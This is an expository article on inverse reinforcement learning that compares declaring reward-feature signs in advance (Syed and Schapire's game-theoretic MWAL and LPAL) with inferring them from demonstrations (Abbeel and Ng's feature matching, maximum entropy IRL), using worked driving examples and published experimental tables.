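# Whether the signs of reward features should be assumed or inferred in inverse reinforcement learning

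## Rewards as weighted features, and what a feature's sign means

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward function behind an agent's behaviour from a record of that behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The inverse problem matters because the reward is often hard to write. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, distance from pedestrians and many other things. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for "driving well", which is much harder than showing somebody how to drive.

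Much of the work on IRL represents the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as a car's speed or number of collisions. The sign of a weight determines whether more of that feature is good or bad. Some designers fix the signs in advance, while others have the algorithm infer them from behaviour. Researchers disagree about which practice is sounder. The choice affects whether a machine can do better than the person it learns from, and what happens when that person drives badly.

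### Policies, features and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function R, which assigns each state a number for how desirable it is. IRL starts with an MDP without its reward function, which Abbeel and Ng write as MDP\R.

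A policy, π, is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. We compare policies by adding up the rewards each collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its undiscounted value. The robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for discounting. γ sets how far-sighted the agent is, and a γ below 1 keeps the total finite when the task never ends.

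Now let φ(s) be a list of k features of state s. The linear reward model is

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s),

where each weight w_i multiplies one feature. The model is less confining than it looks, since a feature may itself be any function of the state, and with a separate feature for every state the model can express any reward at all. What it does demand is that the designer has listed the right features.

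The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average: μ(π) = E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)]. (Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), concede that the name is somewhat misleading, as it drops the words "cumulative" and "discounted".) The value of a policy follows in one line, because the weights are the same at every step and so come out of the sum:

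V(π) = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π).

For any given weights, a policy's value depends only on its k feature expectations, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value.

The learner estimates these numbers for the expert by averaging over demonstrations, which are recorded trajectories of the expert's behaviour. "Expert" means whoever produced the recordings, good or bad. In their driving experiment, Abbeel and Ng used a single two-minute recording for each driving style.

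### What behaviour leaves open

Given an MDP\R (an MDP without its reward function) and some demonstrations, IRL looks for a reward that accounts for the expert's behaviour. In the classical version, the reward must make that behaviour optimal. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) points out that many rewards make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

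The scale of the weights is also arbitrary. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, point out that if a reward r explains the expert's policy, so does λr for any λ ≥ 0. Doubling all the weights doubles the value of every policy without changing their ranking, so only the direction of the weight vector matters.

The zero reward has no signs, whereas multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves every sign unchanged. (Multiplying by a negative number reverses the order of the policies.) Once the zero reward is excluded, the signs would therefore be determined if rescaling were the only remaining freedom. But Neu and Szepesvári add that non-trivial problems have many solutions besides the rescaled ones, and some of these can differ in sign. Suppose that a road has a wall on both sides, so that no car can leave it.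 The off-road feature is then zero under every policy, and a weight of +5 on it fits the driver's behaviour exactly as well as a weight of −5. A weight or sign is identifiable when, under the stated assumptions, no other value explains the data equally well.

The scale of the reward is not always arbitrary. Many methods assume that the expert picks better actions more often, but not always, and under that assumption scaling up the reward implies a more consistent expert. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, therefore counts rescaled rewards as equivalent only when the analyst adjusts the noise to match. Even with a noisy expert, the reward is not unique. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), such an expert's behaviour in a known environment determines the reward only up to a "potential", a function of the state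 whose discounted changes can be added to the reward without altering what the agent does. Narrowing the reward down further requires either restricting its form or choosing a normalisation that fixes the potential. The linear model restricts the form, and stating a feature's sign in advance restricts it further.

### Relevance, sign and size

Knowledge about a feature may include only that it matters, meaning that its weight is not zero. It may also include the weight's sign, or both its sign and size.

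Abbeel and Ng tested the weakest grade by itself. They divided a 128-by-128 grid into 64 blocks, gave each block its own feature, and put reward in only a few of them. In one version, they told the algorithm which blocks had non-zero weights, but not what the weights were. It needed fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than it did without this information. They drew the non-zero weights from between 0 and 1, so all of them were positive, but they did not give the algorithm that fact.

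A driving example shows the difference between a weight's sign and its size. The true reward has a weight of 1 on speed, −10 on collisions and −5 on leaving the road, and three invented policies have the feature expectations below. One learner makes the collision weight too small, at −2, and another gets its size right but its sign wrong, at +10.

| Policy | Speed, collisions, off-road | True value | Value if collision weight is −2 | Value if collision weight is +10 |
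|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Hurried | 10, 1, 0 | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Ramming | 5, 8, 4 | −95 | −31 | 65 |

The learner whose collision weight has the wrong size picks the hurried policy. It accepts a collision for too small a gain in speed, but its reward still penalises collisions, so between two policies alike in everything else it would choose the one with fewer crashes. If the weight has the wrong sign, the learner picks the ramming policy. It gives up speed and even leaves the road to hit more cars, and it hits more of them the better it is at optimising.

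Errors in a weight's size can also be serious. If the true collision weight had been −1,000, the hurried policy would have been catastrophic too. A correct sign guarantees only that the learner never sacrifices other reward to get more of something bad.

The weight on collisions can be negative or positive, depending on the demonstrator. When one of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrators drove "nicely", avoiding other cars above all, the algorithm found a collision weight of −0.0767. For a "nasty" demonstration, in which the driver tried to hit as many cars as possible, the weight was +0.2340. Both signs appear to match the driver's aims, but Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about the weights. That caveat matters for another of their driving styles, in which the driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, crashing into any in the way. The collision weight was +0.0094,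 and its sign alone would wrongly suggest that the driver wanted to hit cars, when he was indifferent to collisions.

### The sign belongs to the encoding

The sign of a feature's weight depends on how the feature is measured. Let c be 1 when the car touches another car and 0 otherwise, and let n = 1 − c be the feature "no collision". Then −10c = 10n − 10, so a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for no collision differ only by a constant of 10 per step.

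The constant is harmless as long as every policy runs for the same number of steps. If the agent can end the episode early or prolong it, the constant matters, because under the bonus version each further step without a crash earns another 10. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* states more generally that constant shifts are harmless only where something controls the episode's length. Using −c instead of 1 − c avoids the problem.

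Syed and Schapire used this freedom to avoid negative weights. In their driving simulator, the collision feature is 0 on contact with another car and ½ otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and ½ otherwise, and the speed feature rises from ½ to 1 as the car goes faster. More is better on all three, so they can require every weight to be non-negative. This puts the whole assumption about signs in the definitions of the features instead of the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, make the same assumption explicitly. Their default search allows only non-negative weights, which presumes that the designer has defined each variable so that larger values are preferred, and they advise a search range that includes negative weights where that fails. One of their example variables is trip duration in seconds, and a designer who used it unchanged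 with the default search would rule out any penalty for a slow journey.

When the designer is unsure whether a feature raises or lowers the reward, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negation. Non-negative weights on the pair can then express either sign, so the designer doesn't have to assume one.

The size of a weight also depends on how its feature is encoded. If speed is measured in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, its weight must shrink by a factor of 3.6 to keep the reward the same. Neu and Szepesvári show that scaling can matter more than one would expect for a learner that tries to come close to the expert's feature expectations. In their example, the two features have equal weights. The learner's policy matches the expert's on the second feature but falls short by a small ε on the first, where the expert's total is zero. If the features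 are then multiplied by λ₁ and λ₂, the ratio of the learner's value to the expert's is 1 − (λ₁/λ₂)·ε/μ₂, where μ₂ is the expert's total on the second feature. This ratio falls without limit as λ₁ grows relative to λ₂. Changing a feature's units never flips the sign of its weight, but reversing the feature's direction does.

Less obviously, the sign of a feature's weight can also change when the other features change. Syed and Schapire take a positive sign to mean that a larger value brings a larger reward "other things being equal", but which things are held equal depends on the list of features. For example, if a "smooth progress" score, equal to speed minus 20 for each collision, replaces plain speed, then the reward speed − 10·collisions becomes progress + 10·collisions. The reward is the same, but the weight on collisions is now positive, because the score subtracts 20 per collision and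 the reward should subtract only 10. A person asked whether collisions are bad would say yes and declare a negative sign, which is wrong for this list of features.

### Recovering the reward and finding a good policy

Arguments about signs often conflate recovering the expert's reward with finding a policy that scores well on the true reward. Abbeel and Ng pursued the second aim. Their guarantee relies on feature matching, which means finding a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's. Such a policy does about as well as the expert under any weights of bounded size, so they never have to learn the true weights.

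Arora and Doshi (2018) reach a similar view in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they consider how to measure success. The distance between the learned reward and the true one is a poor measure, because very different rewards can share an optimal policy, and rewards that differ in only a few places can produce quite different behaviour. Counting the states where the resulting policies disagree is not much better, because one wrong action in a critical state may ruin the task. They settle on the loss in value under the true reward, which is available only in simulation.

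The aims differ most clearly in how much they depend on correct signs. On the walled road above, a learner can drive perfectly with the wrong sign on the feature for leaving the road. If the same reward is used on a road with a grass verge, the car heads for the grass. Arora and Doshi give transfer to changed surroundings as a main reason for wanting a reward and not just a policy. An unsettled sign is a serious fault for that purpose, but it may not matter for imitation on the same road. A learner with correct signs and only rough weight sizes has not recovered the reward, but it may still be able to improve on a bad driver.

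Syed and Schapire would have the designer declare the signs, because a learner that has them can treat the choice of policy as a game against the worst reward they allow, and may outperform the expert. Others would infer the signs from demonstrations, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm did for its nice and nasty drivers, so that the designer's mistaken beliefs about good and bad do not enter the reward. Sceptics argue that behaviour alone cannot determine the signs, since an agent that competently pursues a reward can act exactly like one that perversely pursues the opposite reward. A designer can also combine declaration with inference, using prior knowledge where it exists and further evidence where it does not. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), for example, a robot detects which features its teaching data left underspecified, corrects its prior accordingly and asks a person to choose between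 options that bear on those features.

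## The case for declaring the signs in advance

A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations can do neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Syed and Schapire object to the upper limit, because a learner that copies a bad driver will also drive badly. They propose telling the learner in advance which features are good and which are bad, so that only the sizes of the weights are unknown.

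### A game against the worst permitted reward

If every feature is defined so that more is better, each weight must be zero or positive. Syed and Schapire also require the weights to sum to one, which fixes the scale of the reward and rules out setting every weight to zero.

The learner still does not know the weights, so it prepares for the worst. Imagine an adversary who sees the learner's policy and then picks the permitted weights that make it look worst beside the expert. The learner wants the policy that fares best against this adversary. The improvement over the expert that it can secure is the game value:

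v* = max_ψ min_w [w·μ(ψ) − w·μE].

Here μE denotes the expert's feature expectations and ψ denotes a mixed policy, in which the agent randomly draws one ordinary policy at the start and follows it throughout. The mixture's feature expectations are therefore averages of its members' feature expectations.

The learner's gain over the expert on each feature is given by d = μ(ψ) − μE. The expression in brackets is a weighted average of these gains, which can't be lower than the smallest of them, so the adversary puts all the weight on the feature where the learner has gained least. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, therefore write the problem more simply, as choosing the policy whose smallest gain over the expert across all the features is as large as possible.

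Suppose there are two features and the expert's totals on them are (0.5, 0.3). The learner has two other policies, A with (0.9, 0.4) and B with (0.6, 0.7). A gains 0.4 and 0.1 over the expert, so the adversary puts all the weight on the second feature, which limits A's improvement to 0.1. B gains 0.1 and 0.4, so the adversary limits it to 0.1 by choosing the first feature. A coin toss between A and B has average totals of (0.75, 0.55), which is a gain of 0.25 on both features, so its improvement is 0.25 whatever weights the adversary chooses. The learner can't do better, because with equal weights A and B are each worth exactly 0.25 more than the expert, and so v* = 0.25.

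The game value is never negative, since the learner could copy the expert and gain zero. Syed and Schapire need a slightly longer argument, because their learner mixes only deterministic policies and the expert may act at random. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game has the same value if the adversary moves first. Once the adversary has fixed the weights, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with a known reward. Every such MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which does at least as well as the expert.

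The main attraction of declaring the signs is that the learner can beat the expert without knowing the true weights. If v* is positive, the learner's policy exceeds the expert's by at least v* on every feature, so it beats the expert by at least v* under every permitted set of weights, including the true one.

For v* to be positive, some policy must be better than the expert on every feature. This is stricter than Pareto dominance, which requires a policy to be at least as good as the expert on every feature and better on at least one. If the expert is already perfect on one feature, v* is zero, however badly he does on the rest.

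By the minimax theorem, the adversary can move first without changing v*, so v* is also the smallest amount by which the expert falls short of optimal behaviour, over all the permitted rewards. It is positive exactly when no reward with the declared signs makes the expert optimal. In the example, A beats the expert on both features, so no permitted weights make the expert optimal. Syed and Schapire attribute such a result to a bad expert, but it could equally come from a false sign, and the game provides no way to tell which is the cause.

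### How the algorithm finds the policy

A standard linear program could solve the game if one could write the game out. But the learner has a separate option for every deterministic policy, and an MDP with 20 states and four actions already has about 1.1 trillion of those. Syed and Schapire turn to a method that Freund and Schapire had devised for games too large to write down. Their version is called MWAL, for "multiplicative weights for apprenticeship learning". It estimates μE from the demonstrations, starts with equal weights on all k features, and repeats four steps for T rounds:

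1. Rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
2. Compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
3. Compute the feature expectations of that policy.
4. Multiply the weight of each feature i by β^g_i, where g_i = ((1 − γ)d_i + 2)/4 is the policy's gain on that feature, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) is a constant below 1.

Because β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the more the latest policy gained on it. The next policy is therefore optimized with relatively more weight on the features where the latest one gained little. After the last round, MWAL returns a mixed policy that chooses each of the T policies with equal probability.

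In the example above, A and B are both worth 0.65 under equal weights. If MWAL picks A first, weight moves to the second feature because A gained more on the first, and B is optimal in the next round. B's gains are the mirror image of A's, so they make the weights equal again, and the same two rounds repeat. After any even number of rounds, MWAL returns the coin toss between A and B, which is the best policy available.

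Syed and Schapire's algorithm, MWAL, returns a policy, and the weights it computes along the way are not an estimate of the expert's reward. Arora and Doshi describe MWAL as a game "with weights w as output", which could suggest that it recovers a reward. But at equal weights A and B are worth 0.65 and the expert only 0.4, so the game settles on weights that make the expert the worst of the three, whereas classical IRL looks for weights that make the expert the best.

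Their theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

V(ψ) ≥ V(πE) + v* − ε,

where V(ψ) and V(πE) are the true values of the learner's policy and the expert's. The learner has a floor and no ceiling. The number of rounds must be at least 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²). Here ε′ is a third of what remains of ε after deductions for imperfect planning, shortened demonstrations and features that cannot express the true reward. (A false sign would come under the last of these.) The number of rounds grows as ln k, whereas the bound for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm grows as k ln k, which is a large saving when there are many features.

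The theorem's constants are large. With three features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, and assuming all the deductions are negligible, it requires about 4,450 rounds and, for 95% confidence, about 8,600 demonstrations. An error of 1 is not small here, since a feature that never exceeds 1 has a discounted total of at most 10. The theorem shows that the method is sound, but it is a poor guide to how much data a designer needs in practice. Syed and Schapire also claim no advantage over Abbeel and Ng in the number of demonstrations, because they believe their tighter analysis applies to both algorithms.

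### Leaving a sign open

Syed and Schapire show how much depends on the declared signs by removing them, which they do by adding the negation of every feature to the list. For each feature, the adversary can now choose between the gain d_i and its opposite, −d_i. It picks the largest change in either direction and counts it as a loss, so the learner's worst case becomes −max|d_i|. The learner therefore does best by matching the expert's feature expectations, which makes every d_i zero and gives v* = 0.

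The table shows each policy's worst-case gain in the example when both signs are declared, when only the first feature's sign is declared, and when neither is.

| Policy | Gains over the expert | Both signs declared | Second sign open | Both signs open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.4, 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| B | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Even mix of A and B | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

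Abbeel and Ng's feature matching fits the same scheme. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016) presents the two approaches together, using costs instead of rewards. Abbeel and Ng allow any weight vector of length at most one, with positive or negative entries. The adversary then chooses weights that point directly against the learner's change, d, so the worst case is minus the length of d. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019) also treats both approaches as one problem, in which the designer supplies a convex set of permitted weights.

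Whether the learner can improve on the expert depends on the set of reward weights the adversary can choose from. If the set contains −w whenever it contains w, the adversary can turn any gain over the expert into an equal loss, so copying the expert is the safest choice. A learner that plans for the worst case and doesn't know any of the signs will therefore copy the expert, whichever algorithm it uses.

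Designers will more often be unsure of one or two signs than of all of them. Syed (2010) proves in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* that if the designer adds negated copies of only the doubtful features, the learner's best policy matches the expert exactly on those features. If the policy did better than the expert on a doubtful feature, it would do worse on the negated copy. The adversary would then put all the weight on that copy and the game value would be negative, which is impossible.

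Finding the effect on the game value takes one step beyond Syed's theorem. Suppose that only feature j has an open sign. Whatever policy the learner chooses, the adversary can hold its value to −|d_j| or less by picking either the feature or its negation. No policy can therefore guarantee more than zero, and since v* is never negative, v* = 0. The learner then has no guarantee of beating the expert, even if every other feature's sign is known.

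The same conclusion follows from the second meaning of v*. If a feature and its negation each have a weight of ½, they cancel out and the reward is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell pointed out this degenerate solution, under which any expert is optimal. Declaring signs excludes it only if no sign is left open.

The learner can still improve on the expert when the game value is zero. Suppose the second feature's sign is open and another policy, C, has totals of (0.8, 0.3). C matches the expert on the second feature and gains 0.3 on the first, whose sign the designer has declared. It is never worse than the expert, and it is better whenever the first feature carries any weight. But the worst-case objective gives C and a copy of the expert the same score, zero, so whether the learner finds C depends on how its algorithm breaks ties. Without C, the learner has to copy the expert outright, because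 A and B both change the second feature.

Syed treats the number of features as a measure of how much the learner knows. With one feature of known sign, the reward is known up to scale and the task is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the designer instead supplies one feature for each state and the negation of each feature, the learner knows nothing about the reward and must copy the expert. Between these extremes, each additional feature gives the adversary another option, so adding features cannot increase v*.

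The designer must still choose units after declaring the signs. Doubling the first feature in the example moves the best mixture from an even split to A with probability 2/9 and B with probability 7/9. In the original units, the gains become about 0.17 and 0.33. The policy still beats the expert on both features because multiplying a gain by a positive number cannot change its sign. Units therefore affect which improvement the learner chooses, but not whether v* is positive.

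### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a small driving simulator with randomly generated traffic on a three-lane highway, using the collision, off-road and speed features described earlier.

"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" tests its algorithm, MWAL, with two invented driving experts. The "fast" expert drove at top speed and was indifferent to collisions. The "bad" expert drove at the lowest speed and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. The paper also runs MWAL without demonstrations, which only requires setting the expert's feature totals, μE, to zero. The learner then looks for the policy whose smallest feature total is as large as possible. Feature matching has no equivalent because it needs an expert's feature totals to match.

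| Demonstrations | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| | MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts exactly, including their faults. When trained on the bad expert's demonstrations, MWAL drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. Of the cases with demonstrations, only this one had a positive v*, because the learner could improve on all three features at once.

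In the table, MWAL's results after the bad expert are the same as its results with no expert, so the good driving came from what the designers had built into the features, above all the declared signs. Syed says that the learner in effect ignores this demonstrator. The experiment is good evidence that declared signs can protect a learner from bad demonstrations, but it does not show that the learner learned anything from them.

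The result also counts as an improvement only if the assumed signs are right. The bad expert drove much like Abbeel and Ng's "nasty" driver, whose preference for collisions their algorithm represented with a positive weight. Syed and Schapire's algorithm could not represent such a preference, so it treated the same kind of driving as incompetence.

The fast expert shows a limit of knowing only the signs. He was already at the maximum on speed, so v* was zero, and the theorem guaranteed only that the learner would do about as well as he did. MWAL had less than half as many collisions as he did, but it still hit a car every two seconds on average. Syed explains that it did not slow down because the true reward might depend on speed alone, in which case any slower driver would do worse than the expert. The signs do not determine how much speed to trade for fewer collisions, so the learner cannot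 give up any. The bad expert was more useful for learning to avoid collisions, because he was good at nothing and so did not restrict the learner in this way.

Syed and colleagues describe v* as "a kind of insurance against bad experts". It is positive only when the learner can beat the expert on every feature.

The cautious driving in the last row is also partly due to how the designers encoded speed. The lowest value of the speed feature, ½, equals the highest value of the other two. With no expert to compare against, the speed total can therefore never be smaller than the collision or off-road total, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing speed, and safety comes first. If speed had run from 0 to ½ like the others, a careful driver at medium speed would have had a smaller total for speed than for the other two features, and a faster policy with a few collisions could have scored higher.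 When there is an expert, a constant offset like this cancels because it adds the same amount to the learner's total and the expert's.

This is an early result from a toy problem. The designers knew the right signs for the three features, constructed the experts to illustrate the theory, and reported no error ranges in their table. They did not test what happens when a declared sign is wrong. The experiment confirms that the mechanism works as the theory predicts in a setting where hardly anyone would dispute that collisions are bad.

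### A faster solver and a harder test

Syed and colleagues later found a more direct way to solve the game. Since the adversary's best reply is always a single feature, the learner only has to find the policy whose smallest gain on any feature is as large as possible. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. Feature totals are linear in these numbers, and linear equations ensure that the numbers belong to a real policy, so the problem becomes one linear program of manageable size. They call the method LPAL, for "linear programming apprenticeship learning".

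LPAL has the same guarantee as MWAL, but it returns a single policy instead of a random mixture of policies. It is also much faster. On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, LPAL took 11 seconds to come within 5% of the expert's value, while the two standard versions of MWAL took 1,402 and 2,321 seconds.

The experts in the speed tests were optimal. For a harder test, Syed and colleagues went back to the driving simulator and designed three experts, each as good as possible on one feature and mediocre on the other two. They then calculated the value of every policy under 10,000 randomly drawn sets of reward weights and averaged the results.

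| Expert's strength | Expert | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Both methods beat every expert on average, MWAL by the larger margin each time. The theorems explain neither result. Each expert was at the maximum on one feature, so v* was zero in all three cases and the theorems did not guarantee any improvement. Syed and colleagues suggest that several policies were better than the expert's, and that LPAL selected one of the weaker ones.

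In his thesis, Syed offers a more specific explanation, though he calls it speculation. Under certain technical conditions, the method behind MWAL finds a policy that makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. He calls this policy lexicographically optimal. In the earlier example, this rule would choose C over a copy of the expert. Syed also proves that these policies are unaffected by some changes of units that would distort an ordinary solution of the game. If he is right about the experiment, v* understates the benefit of declaring signs. Declared signs can help even when the expert excels at something, provided that the algorithm keeps improving the other features beyond what v* guarantees.

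### What the designer has to supply

All these methods require the designer to supply features whose signs are already correct. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, work with a recent form of the same game, in which the true cost is a weighted average of known cost functions. They note that researchers take these functions as given, although in practice someone must first determine them, which is generally difficult. Their own method requires the designer to supply a guess at the whole cost function as well as the signs, and it penalises departures from that guess.

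Ho and Ermon (2016) make a stronger objection in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They argue that methods of this kind usually fail to reproduce the expert's behaviour unless someone designs the features very carefully. They reason that playing the game with an added term that favours randomness in the policy is equivalent to running IRL with the reward confined to the designer's permitted set, then running reinforcement learning on the result. If no reward in that set explains the expert well, the learner cannot recover the expert's policy.

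This is a serious defect for a designer who wants imitation. But the case Ho and Ermon describe as failure, in which no permitted reward accounts for the expert, is close to the case in which v* is positive and Syed and Schapire's learner outperforms the expert. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the expert's behaviour should be the standard of success.

Whether to declare the signs in advance depends on the task. Ho and colleagues trained a learner to reproduce three styles of highway driving and let the reward weights take either sign. The human tailgater spent 99.5 seconds behind other cars, and the learner that imitated him spent 71.4 seconds. The learner that imitated an evasive driver spent 4.6 seconds. If the designers had declared in advance that following closely is bad, a learner built to improve on its teacher would have treated tailgating as a fault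 to correct.

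## The case for inferring the signs from demonstrations

Inferring the signs is useful when the designer doesn't know them or when finding them out is the goal. For example, a designer who wants to imitate a tailgater has to find out that he likes driving close to other cars, and his driving is the best evidence of it. Assuming the sign in advance would mean deciding what he likes without looking at that evidence.

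*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives examples of work that aims to learn the reward itself. A biologist modelling how an animal learns wants to know what the animal likes and dislikes. A programmer whose poker program exploits an opponent's fondness for certain hands wants to know the opponent's preferences. In both cases, it doesn't matter whether the preferences are sensible. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* also lists finding the reward a natural system is optimizing as one use of IRL.

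Designers can also be confident about a sign and wrong. For example, nearly anyone would confidently choose the wrong sign for collisions once the "smooth progress" score had replaced plain speed. An algorithm that fits the weights to behaviour can get that sign right, because the driver responds to the total reward, not to the names of its features.

Inferring a sign is different from leaving it open. Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL estimate the sign, whereas Abbeel and Ng's feature matching works without knowing it. Syed and Schapire's learner copies the expert on a feature whose sign is in doubt, but doesn't learn which sign is correct.

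### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng assume only that the true weight vector w has a length of at most 1. Suppose that the learner's policy ψ has feature expectations within a distance ε of the expert's. Then, for every such w,

|w·μ(ψ) − w·μE| ≤ ‖w‖·‖μ(ψ) − μE‖ ≤ ε.

The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. This holds whatever the signs of the weights. The learner can therefore be safe without knowing whether collisions are good or bad, because it has about as many collisions as the expert does.

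The drawback is that the bound also keeps the learner from doing much better than the expert. If the earlier driving reward, with weights of 1 on speed, −10 on collisions and −5 on leaving the road, is rescaled so that the weight vector has length 1, the careful policy has a value of 0.53 and the ramming policy −8.46. A learner that matches a ramming expert to within 0.1 then has a value between −8.56 and −8.36, so it drives about as badly as the expert.

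Abbeel and Ng give two versions of their algorithm. The simpler one starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Set the weights to the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's.
2. Find an optimal policy for those weights.
3. Mix the new policy with the old mixture in whatever proportion brings the learner closest to the expert.

The procedure stops when the remaining distance is at most ε. A positive weight means that the expert currently has more of the feature than the learner, which is not quite the same as the expert liking it.

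A small example shows the difference. Suppose there are three driving policies. The careful and hurried policies from earlier have speed and collision totals of (6, 0) and (10, 1), and an aimless policy has (5, 6). The expert's totals are (8, 1). If the learner starts with the aimless policy, the first weights are (3, −5), which have the expected signs. The hurried policy is optimal for these weights, and the best mixture of aimless and hurried driving has totals of (9, 2), so the next weights are (−1, −1). The careful policy is optimal for those, and after the next mixing step the weights are about (0.15, −0.23). The sign on speed changed from positive to negative and back while the expert's behaviour stayed the same, because the second set of weights only corrected a mixture that had become too fast.

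This helps to explain why Abbeel and Ng offer no guarantee about the weights, even though the published ones mostly make sense. Besides the "nice" and "nasty" drivers, they demonstrated a driver who left the right lane only to avoid cars, and another who drove off the road on the right and came back onto it to hit them. The collision weight was −0.1056 for the driver who avoided cars and +0.1079 for the one who hit them. The driver who hit cars spent 71% of his time off the road to the right, and the weight on that feature was +0.0564. Assuming that leaving the road is bad would have ruled out this positive weight.

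The designer's own judgement can still enter at the end. Abbeel and Ng show that, whatever the true weights are, at least one of the policies their algorithm finds does as well as the expert to within ε. They suggest that the designer look through the policies and choose an acceptable one, as they did in the driving experiment. That policy may well be better than the expert's, but a designer who chooses it because it has fewer collisions has assumed the sign of the collision feature rather than inferred it from the demonstrations.

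### Comparing the expert with undirected behaviour

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that feature matching is ambiguous. Many mixtures of policies can have the same feature totals, and Abbeel and Ng give no principle for choosing among them. Some of these mixtures favour particular paths for reasons unrelated to the features.

Their solution is to choose the distribution over paths that matches the expert's totals and is otherwise as evenly spread as possible. Entropy is the standard measure of how evenly a distribution is spread, hence the name. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution that results is

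P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w),

where ζ is a path, f(ζ) lists its feature totals (without discounting), and Z(w) is the sum of exp(w·f(ζ)) over all paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The learner then looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. If f̃ is the average of the demonstrated totals, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is w·f̃ − ln Z(w). Differentiating it with respect to the weights gives the gradient,

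f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ),

which is the expert's feature totals minus the model's. When the expert has more of a feature than the model predicts, the algorithm raises its weight, and when he has less, it lowers the weight. At the best weights the two sets of totals are equal, so the fitted model matches the expert's features and comes with Abbeel and Ng's two-sided guarantee.

The natural starting point is w = 0, where every path has zero reward and the model treats all paths as equally likely. The first gradient therefore compares the expert with an agent that has no aims. The table shows this for the driving example, assuming the three ways of driving are the only possible paths.

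| Way of driving | Speed, collisions | Probability at w = 0 | Probability at the best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimless | 5, 6 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Careful | 6, 0 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Hurried | 10, 1 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Average totals | | 7, 2.33 | 8, 1 |

At w = 0, the average totals for speed and collisions are (7, 2.33) for the model and (8, 1) for the expert, so the gradient is (1, −1.33). Speed therefore gets a positive weight and collisions get a negative one. The best weights are about (0.13, −0.25), and unlike the weights in Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, they are the only ones that fit. The expert hits a car, but an aimless driver would hit more on average, so we can infer that the expert dislikes collisions.

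With a single feature, the first gradient gives the weight's final sign, because the log-probability has only one peak and the algorithm climbs towards it. With several features, a weight can change sign as the others adjust, particularly when the features tend to occur together.

The algorithm works backwards from the possible end states to calculate how likely each action is in each state, then forwards from the starting state to count how often each state is visited under the model. Those counts give the model's feature totals without listing every path, which would be infeasible on a real road network.

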